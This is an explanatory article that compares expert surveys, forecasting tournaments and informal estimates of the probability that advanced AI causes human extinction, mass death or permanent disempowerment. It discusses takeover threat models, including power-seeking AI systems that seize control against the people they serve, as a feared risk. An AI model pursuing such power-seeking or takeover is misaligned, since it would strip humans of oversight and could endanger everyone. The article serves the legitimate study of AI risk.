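# Would advanced AI kill all of humanity within the next century? Expert and informal forecasts compared

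## What the question asks: extinction, mass death or loss of control

Human extinction from artificial intelligence would mean that AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human. The idea predates the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once people built an "ultraintelligent" machine, they would never need to invent anything else. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, built on Good's argument and predicted machines that would design still more intelligent successors at an accelerating rate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) traces today's extinction warnings to a 1983 essay by Vinge, but calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear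 war, as did the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable systems.

Estimates of the danger range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because people are answering different questions. Some mean the death of everyone. Others mean a disaster that kills much of humanity but not all, or a future in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, while AI systems decide what happens. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that p(doom), the popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster, can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

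### Where researchers draw the lines

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict definition of extinction, in which no human is left alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and practised forecasters estimated long-range dangers, defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. This broader definition includes some futures in which a few thousand survivors might recover. The difference is probably small in practice, since few disasters would kill almost all of the more than eight billion people alive but spare a few thousand.

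The usual threshold for mass death is 10% of humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines it more narrowly, counting only people who were already living when a given five years began, and requiring that over a tenth of them have died by the time those years are up. Today that means over 800 million deaths. The definition has no upper limit, so it covers both a pandemic that kills one person in nine and a war that leaves a few million alive.

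Forecasts differ considerably between these two thresholds. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions, gave a median probability by 2100 of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction by AI, less than a fifth as high.

Loss of control is harder to define. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without anyone dying. People might hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until the institutions that could reverse the handover no longer work. Ordinary delegation does not qualify, because people can still take the decisions back.

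Policymakers use "loss of control" more loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from legislation, official reports and research papers and found no agreement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible. The International AI Safety Report, a consensus review by a large group of experts, includes the lack of a clear path to regaining control in its definition. Stix and colleagues propose a scale that runs from events that cause some harm and are easy to contain to events that end in human extinction. A "20% chance of loss of control" could therefore refer to anything from an expensive incident to extinction. AI takeover is a narrower term for AI systems gaining decisive control against the wishes of the people they were built to serve.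 It does not specify what happens to those people afterwards.

Philosophers often use a wider category than extinction, existential catastrophe. Bales, writing about AI, adopts Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", with human extinction as the paradigm case. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards extinction as a useful concept in its own right but too narrow to cover every case of interest.

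Lost potential is difficult to measure, so the Forecasting Research Institute used numerical thresholds instead in a 2023 study that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million, in either case for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but it excludes much of what people fear from a takeover, such as AI systems permanently ruling a world of eight billion well-fed people.

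*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, instead combined the outcomes by asking for a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who put extinction at 1% and permanent subjection at 20% would have answered 21%. Nobody could recover the two parts from that answer, so it is a mistake to quote such a figure as the chance that AI kills everyone.

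The outcomes overlap. Extinction normally counts as an existential catastrophe, but most of the other combinations can come apart.

| Outcome | Threshold | What it can happen without |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans alive (in the 2022 tournament, fewer than 5,000) | An AI takeover, if people use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone; a five-year catastrophe, if numbers dwindle over generations |
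| Catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction or disempowerment, if survivors rebuild and stay in charge |
| Disempowerment | Humans lose control over the future for good | Any deaths at all |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity's long-term prospects are gone for good | Extinction or mass death, if the survivors never regain control |

### How to read the numbers

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. The figures in this debate are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance considers it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty balls.

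Even a sincere estimate can be unstable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis of how AI systems might disempower humanity, Carlsmith (2022) admits that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He published figures anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" communicates less and makes productive disagreement harder.

Studies then summarise many people's beliefs as one number, usually a median (the middle answer) or a mean (the total divided by the number of answers). If five people say 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 14%. Answers about AI risk tend to follow this pattern, with many low figures and a few very high ones. Reporting only the mean can make a mostly sceptical group look alarmed, while reporting only the median hides the alarmed minority. Multiplying the medians from two questions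 can also produce a figure that nobody in the group believes, because the two middle answers may come from different people.

A conditional forecast assumes that another event happens first. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most mental work) by 2070, and gives extinction a 10% chance if AGI arrives by then and no chance otherwise. Their conditional forecast of extinction is 10%, and their unconditional forecast is 5%.

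Some studies ask both conditional and unconditional questions. In the survey of AI researchers, respondents had to assume that machines would reach a high level of intelligence at some point for a question about good and bad long-run outcomes, but not for the questions about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the main extinction question was unconditional, but a follow-up questionnaire told people to assume AGI by 2070. Hadshar notes that the follow-up also dropped the 5,000-person threshold and left "extinction" undefined, so the condition was not the only difference between the two questions.

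### Why the deadline matters

Forecasting studies often use the deadline "by 2100", which people often treat as "this century" or "within a hundred years". At the end of 2026, that deadline is 74 years away, while a full century runs to 2126. Ord's estimates, from a 2020 book, run to 2120 and concern existential catastrophe. Hadshar warns against comparing them directly with the tournament's for both reasons.

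Converting one deadline into another takes an assumption about how the danger spreads over time. The simplest is that it stays the same every year. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, uses that assumption to turn a figure for a whole period into an annual one. If R is the chance of extinction over n years, the chance in any single year is

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

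and the chance over some other span of k years is 1 − (1 − r)^k. Take an invented forecast of 5% by 2100. Over 74 years that works out at roughly 0.07% a year, and over a full century at 6.7%. The correction is worth making, though it is small beside the disagreements between forecasters.

The assumption itself causes much larger errors. If humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction in every decade, its chance of surviving ten decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so its chance of extinction within the century is about 65%.

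The danger from AI may not be steady at all. It could be concentrated in the few years when superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental work) first appears. If people come through those years with reliable control over the new systems, or with systems that want them to flourish, little danger may remain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula that handles any such pattern. Write m(s) for the hazard at time s, meaning the rate at which extinction threatens at that moment if it has not already happened. The chance that humanity is still alive at time t is then

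M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

A forecast for the century combines the risk from every year, so a short period of high risk and a long period of low risk can produce the same figure. If the chance of extinction is 10% in the decade when superintelligence arrives and 0.1% in each of the other nine decades, the chance over the century is 10.8%.

A forecaster who says "10% within ten years" could put the risk over the century at 11% or 65%, depending on what they expect after the first decade. Two people who both put extinction at 30% over the next thousand years could still disagree sharply about the risk by 2126, if one expects nearly all of the danger early and the other spreads it evenly.

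### Three steps to extinction

People who disagree about extinction sometimes agree about most of what would lead up to it, and breaking the forecast into steps helps to locate the dispute. For extinction that comes through an AI takeover, three steps are enough:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(capable AI) × P(takeover | capable AI) × P(everyone dies | takeover)

The upright bar means "given", and "capable AI" means AI able enough to threaten human control. All the factors need the same deadline.

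Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that developers build such AI within a century, a 25% chance of takeover if they do, and a 30% chance that everyone dies if a takeover happens. This person's overall chance of extinction is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. The same estimates imply a 20% chance of takeover, and a 7.5% chance of extinction if developers build the AI. A journalist could report any of these three figures as the person's p(doom). If only the last estimate changed, from 30% to 5%, the overall chance of extinction would fall to 1%, but the chance of takeover would still be 20%.

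Carlsmith applied this method to a different endpoint, multiplying six probabilities. The first was a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer it. The later steps covered the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of making them safe, the damage they might do, and whether that damage would grow until nearly everyone was permanently disempowered. He estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. No step concerned the death of every human, so neither figure is a forecast of extinction.

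He also listed what can go wrong when multiplying probabilities this way. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance that everyone dies after a takeover, for instance, assumes that AI systems have already beaten every safeguard, so someone who pictures today's world will probably guess too low. The number of steps also matters, because someone who never goes above 90% on any step will get at most about 35% from a chain of ten, however strong the case for each. Using fewer steps may not solve this, since one broad question can hide several things that all have to happen. When Carlsmith put low and high values into his own chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

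A product of this kind is also a lower bound, because the outcome can happen without one of the steps. The three-step version leaves out every route to extinction that involves no takeover. A small group could use AI to design a pathogen and release it. Governments in full control of their AI systems could fight a war with weapons those systems had invented. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about calculations that count only the disasters following a civilisation-scale catastrophe. They say the total should also include disasters that happen without one, unless someone explicitly assumes that their probability is zero. If the person in the invented example gave extinction by AI without a takeover a 2% chance, the full figure would be 8%. For someone who fears human misuse more than disobedient machines, most of the total could come from that extra term.

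## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Since 2022, researchers have asked machine-learning authors, superforecasters, economists, national security officials and people who work full time on AI risk how likely an AI disaster is. The medians for this century run from 0.12% to 25%. The studies covered different outcomes and different groups of people, most of whom volunteered or were invited. Of the studies below, only the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced worked-out forecasts of extinction by AI alone, separate from disempowerment and smaller disasters. Its forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

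### Specialist groups in 2025 and 2026

The newest survey, announced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), covered 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, including former US under secretaries and retired flag officers. In the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. A third expected humans to permanently lose control of AI within ten years.

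These are shares of respondents, so the second figure is not a 33% probability of disempowerment. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili called respondents very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most of them did not expect an irreversible loss of control. Ten million deaths is also far below the usual threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than eighty times as high. The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, supported the survey. If invitees knew about this support, it may have attracted some officials and put off others.

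Every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom the organisers chose from industry, academia and policy. LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

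In the panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, assuming a particular pace of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

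The 2% and 10% figures each assume a particular scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who agreed with both, and thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, would put the overall chance at 6%. The forecasts for different dates also give a rough idea of when the experts expect the danger. In the rapid scenario, their median rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by five between 2050 and 2100. The annual risk roughly halves after 2050 but continues, whereas it might disappear if the only danger came when very capable AI first arrived.

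The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if AI advances rapidly. It then calculated how much of each respondent's estimate came from AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one.

The institute's summary of the wave gives no superforecaster or public medians for an AI catastrophe, and no extinction forecasts from any group. It does give all three groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters are usually the sceptics in this debate, yet they thought serious harm from AI was slightly more likely than the experts did, so their doubts about extinction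 must rest on something other than a belief that AI is safe.

Surveys that set a lower threshold for catastrophe can report much higher probabilities. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, used the Delphi method, in which people answer, see the group's answers, and then answer again. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if everyone carried on as usual. With practical mitigations in place, five types stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and unemployment and inequality. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as catastrophic. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion but killed no one would therefore meet the study's definition but fall far short of LEAP's, so the Delphi results do not contradict LEAP's 1% by 2030.

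People who work on these risks professionally give much higher figures, even for the worst outcomes. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody gave a figure below 5%, and nine people gave 70% or higher.

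The question did not name AI as the cause, although most of the published comments concern AI. Respondents also disagreed about what the question meant, so two people with the same expectations could have given very different answers. One put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, but added that a future without human control might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

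Selection bias almost certainly raised the summit's figures. The organisers accepted a critic's point that the event favoured people with a particular outlook, and someone who considers the danger negligible is unlikely to build a career on it. The attendees have probably thought about the question for longer than anyone else, so their answers are useful, but those answers cannot be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general.

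METR (2025), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, to estimate the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed over some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems were beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%.

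The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would happen to society. Participants considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. These 18 people, at least, disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do to the world than about whether it was coming.

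The full write-up of the pilot also reports a median of 0.15% by 2100, which people often quote as the superforecasters' p(doom). The organisers had asked for an intuitive impression of the risk, not a detailed forecast. With ten people, the median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, so one person changing their answer could move it a long way. The sample of eight experts is no more reliable. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that they do not represent AI experts generally.

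Surveys that recruit openly on the internet also tend to attract people who are worried about AI. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions about AI progress in 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI describes the respondents as, roughly, junior AI professionals with views fairly common among people who work on AI safety. When the research group AI Impacts asked a much broader pool of published AI researchers a very similar question, 38% gave a chance of 10% or more.

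### What AI researchers have answered

The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers. Of these, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 replies by hand (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the replies, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%) and disempowerment (1%).

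Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with the apocalypse, and the replies support this, but they don't measure how likely researchers think it is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fake videos because they already exist. Others may think extinction is improbable but worry about it most because it would be so bad. AI Impacts' respondents fit this pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and that the median estimate for the chance of extinction or something comparable was 5%.

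AI Impacts carried out that survey in October 2023, and a journal published the results two years later. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues. Almost all of them answered one general question about outcomes, and most also received one of three more specific questions at random:

- **The general question.** Respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run result, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad was 5% and the mean 9%.
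- **Any AI cause, no time limit.** How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? The median among 1,321 people was 5%.
- **Loss of control, no time limit.** How likely is it that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause that same outcome? The median among 661 people was 10%.
- **Any AI cause, within 100 years.** How likely are AI advances to cause that outcome within the next century? The median among 655 people was 5%.

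Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave the outcome at least a 10% chance. The answers were not entirely coherent, because the question about loss of control received a higher figure than the question about any cause, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency could have arisen without anyone contradicting themselves.

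Very high answers from a minority pull the means up here as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the question about any AI cause without a time limit. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The general question had a lower mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

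Katja Grace, who led the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she suspects extinction in the strict sense may account for only a small part of the combined 5%. Some respondents commented on other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers more often express concerns other than extinction.

Self-selection is a weak objection to the Grace survey. AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, often $50. Fifteen per cent took part, and 95% of those who started reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme results, good or bad. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of the danger. The first imbalance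 therefore raises the survey's estimate of the danger, and the second lowers it.

Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or comparable disempowerment was also 5%, so people already deeply worried about AI cannot have produced the headline figure by themselves. The 85% who never answered are harder to account for. AI Impacts later asked people who declined its 2024 survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they feared the consequences of such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. If many nonrespondents felt the same way, the true median would be lower, and checking the people who answered cannot rule that out.

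The UCL survey has the same weakness to a greater degree, with a response rate of 4% according to AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in the comparison. The response rate doesn't show which way the missing researchers would have moved the results.

The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers did not become more pessimistic even though they expected powerful AI sooner, with the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moving from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ listed the results as still to come, so the series has no published figure from after October 2023.

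Other surveys of similar populations have found somewhat less concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 answered, and agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible does not imply a particular probability.

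### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters were giving far lower figures than AI specialists well before METR's pilot. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study of worried and sceptical people in 2023 to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people for each side, with nine superforecasters among the sceptics, and had them work through their disagreement over eight weeks in April and May. The worried participants were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common.

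At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians cannot show how common either view is. The small change in the medians is more informative, because the two groups still differed by more than a hundredfold after weeks of argument with well-prepared opponents.

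The institute had set up this exchange because of what happened in its 2022 tournament (the XPT). According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Some of the experts specialised in AI, while others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. From June to October, the participants worked through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's written arguments before its members settled on final forecasts. The organisers rewarded participants for their own accuracy and for persuasive reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

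The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts on nuclear and biological risks put the chance of extinction by AI at 2%, and generalists in existential risk put it at 4.75%. The disagreement extended beyond AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 20% and 9%. Some of the gap over AI may therefore reflect a general difference in how experts and superforecasters think about disasters.

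The median extinction forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters differed by a factor of eight, but individual forecasts varied far more. Across both groups together, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of several hundred thousand. The medians themselves are uncertain because few people took part. The 95% confidence interval was 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters', so the two overlap slightly.

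The way the experts were recruited probably raised their figures. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had trouble finding experts willing to spend months on the project, and those who agreed may have been unusually open to the idea that humanity could go extinct this century. The superforecasters qualified by forecasting accurately on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two. This could mean they were better calibrated than the experts, but it could also favour people who habitually predict little change. That habit works well for most short-range questions but would make their forecasts badly wrong if AI broke the pattern.

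### The results side by side

The 2022 tournament and LEAP's ninth wave, four years apart, defined a catastrophe similarly enough to be roughly compared. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of one by 2100, while LEAP's experts gave 2% or 10%, depending on the pace of progress. The estimates did not rise even though AI improved enormously in between. But LEAP also counts economists and think-tank researchers as experts. If they are more sceptical, concern among AI specialists could have risen without raising LEAP's figures above the tournament's.

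The figures below are median probabilities, except in the national security row, which gives shares of respondents. A dash means the study's published results give no separate figure for that outcome.

| Study | Who answered | Extinction by AI | AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die) | Disempowerment | Combined or looser outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security survey, published September 2026 | 111 practitioners and policymakers | – | – | 33% of respondents expected irreversible loss of control within 10 years | 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe killing 10 million |
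| LEAP, ninth wave, May–June 2026 | Experts from a standing panel | – | By 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | – | – | – | 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause |
| METR pilot, 2025 | 10 superforecasters | – | – | – | 0.15% by 2100, an intuitive impression of p(doom) |
| AI Impacts, October 2023, 100-year question | 655 AI researchers | – | – | – | 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment |
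| AI Impacts, October 2023, no time limit | 1,321 AI researchers on any AI cause; 661 on loss of control | – | – | – | 5% for any AI cause, 10% for loss of control (same outcome as above) |
| Adversarial collaboration, April–May 2023 | 11 worried participants, 11 sceptics | – | – | – | Existential catastrophe by 2100: 20% (worried), 0.12% (sceptics) |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Specialists among the 89 experts | 3% by 2100 | 12% by 2100 | – | – |
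| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 80 superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 2.13% by 2100 | – | – |

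## What people say informally: personal estimates, audiences and opinion polls

Most people who offer an opinion on AI and extinction do so outside forecasting studies, in forum posts, interviews with journalists, audience votes at public lectures or opinion polls. Few have to say exactly what they mean by disaster or when they expect it. Their answers range from practically zero to 99.99%.

### The range of answers

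Some people expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The best-known statement of this view is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence. The title is a conditional forecast, so someone could accept it and still expect humanity to survive, because governments might stop anyone from building such a system.

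Others expect mass death with survivors. One forum commenter thought an AI system that seized control would probably not kill everyone, but would very likely kill billions. The commenter preferred to estimate the chance of a "violent" takeover, in which many people die or are harmed. Such a takeover could be both a catastrophe and a disempowerment without being an extinction, but in casual conversation people would include it in their p(doom).

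The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction so unlikely that he sees no point in discussing it, but he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate. A blog commenter doubted that AI would cause extinction, arguing that computers have no free will and only ever follow their software. Another replied that the chess program Stockfish also just follows its software, yet it can beat Magnus Carlsen. The Stockfish example shows that a machine can outplay people without free will, but winning at chess is very different from killing everyone.

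Even self-described optimists can give figures well above zero. One blogger, a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, put the odds at one in fifty that AI will kill everyone or take the world out of human hands. An essay arguing that humanity is not definitely doomed gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, and a 70% chance that researchers solve the problem if ordinary training does not. That leaves about an 8% chance (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) that none of these things happens. The essay then lowered this estimate further, partly because an AI system might try something terrible before it was strong enough to succeed, and its failure would warn people.

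A fourth group declines to guess. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, although he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. His colleague Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe called it "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone. Both commented during a few weeks in September 2026 when millions of people heard such estimates for the first time.

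### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon, a researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His claim is that they think this is possible, which doesn't imply any particular probability.

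Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

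Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied within an hour and a half. He said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Lambert credits Hubinger with making clear that he meant the death of every human. Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times the median that superforecasters gave in 2022 for extinction by AI, even though his covers ten years and theirs covered 78.

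Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from other researchers who agreed with the warning. Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, said the sentiment was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. None of the three gave a numerical estimate.

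Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once led the US government's AI safety work, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent on 9 September. He had long been one of the field's more hopeful voices, but in his statement he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that "most people could die" if humanity lost control of superintelligence, but his percentages seem to refer to the loss of control, so neither is an estimate of extinction. They also imply that the annual risk will rise, since a steady 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years.

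Later in the month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction itself at 10% or more in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, and called that "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported his estimate on 29 September without giving a time frame, so it could be about as alarming as Hubinger's or much less so.

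We can't tell from the replies how common these views are inside the companies, because people who agreed with Coxon had a reason to post and Zeteo was looking for researchers sounding the alarm. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share his outlook, but he is not sure they are a majority. There is other evidence of wide concern, since in July more than 1,100 employees of such companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). But someone with a p(doom) of 1% could also sign that letter. The 2023 survey of published AI researchers is a better guide to probability estimates, and estimates of 10% or more for extinction or permanent disempowerment were already common then.

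Many people suspected that Hubinger's post was a publicity stunt, as Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how some took it for fear marketing, on the theory that a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving. The marketing theory also fits badly with Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan, since investors would not want to hear that. Lambert's criticism is harder to dismiss. He believes the researchers are sincere but says that working in a company where everyone shares the same intense outlook distorts their forecasts.

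Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. He also published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, but did not propose stopping.

### Estimates from well-known people

Journalists covering the episode often listed famous people's estimates side by side, despite large differences in what each person was predicting. The blogger Goedecke, for example, uses p(doom) only for the chance that AI kills everyone, which is narrower than many people's usage. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that many people never specify a time limit.

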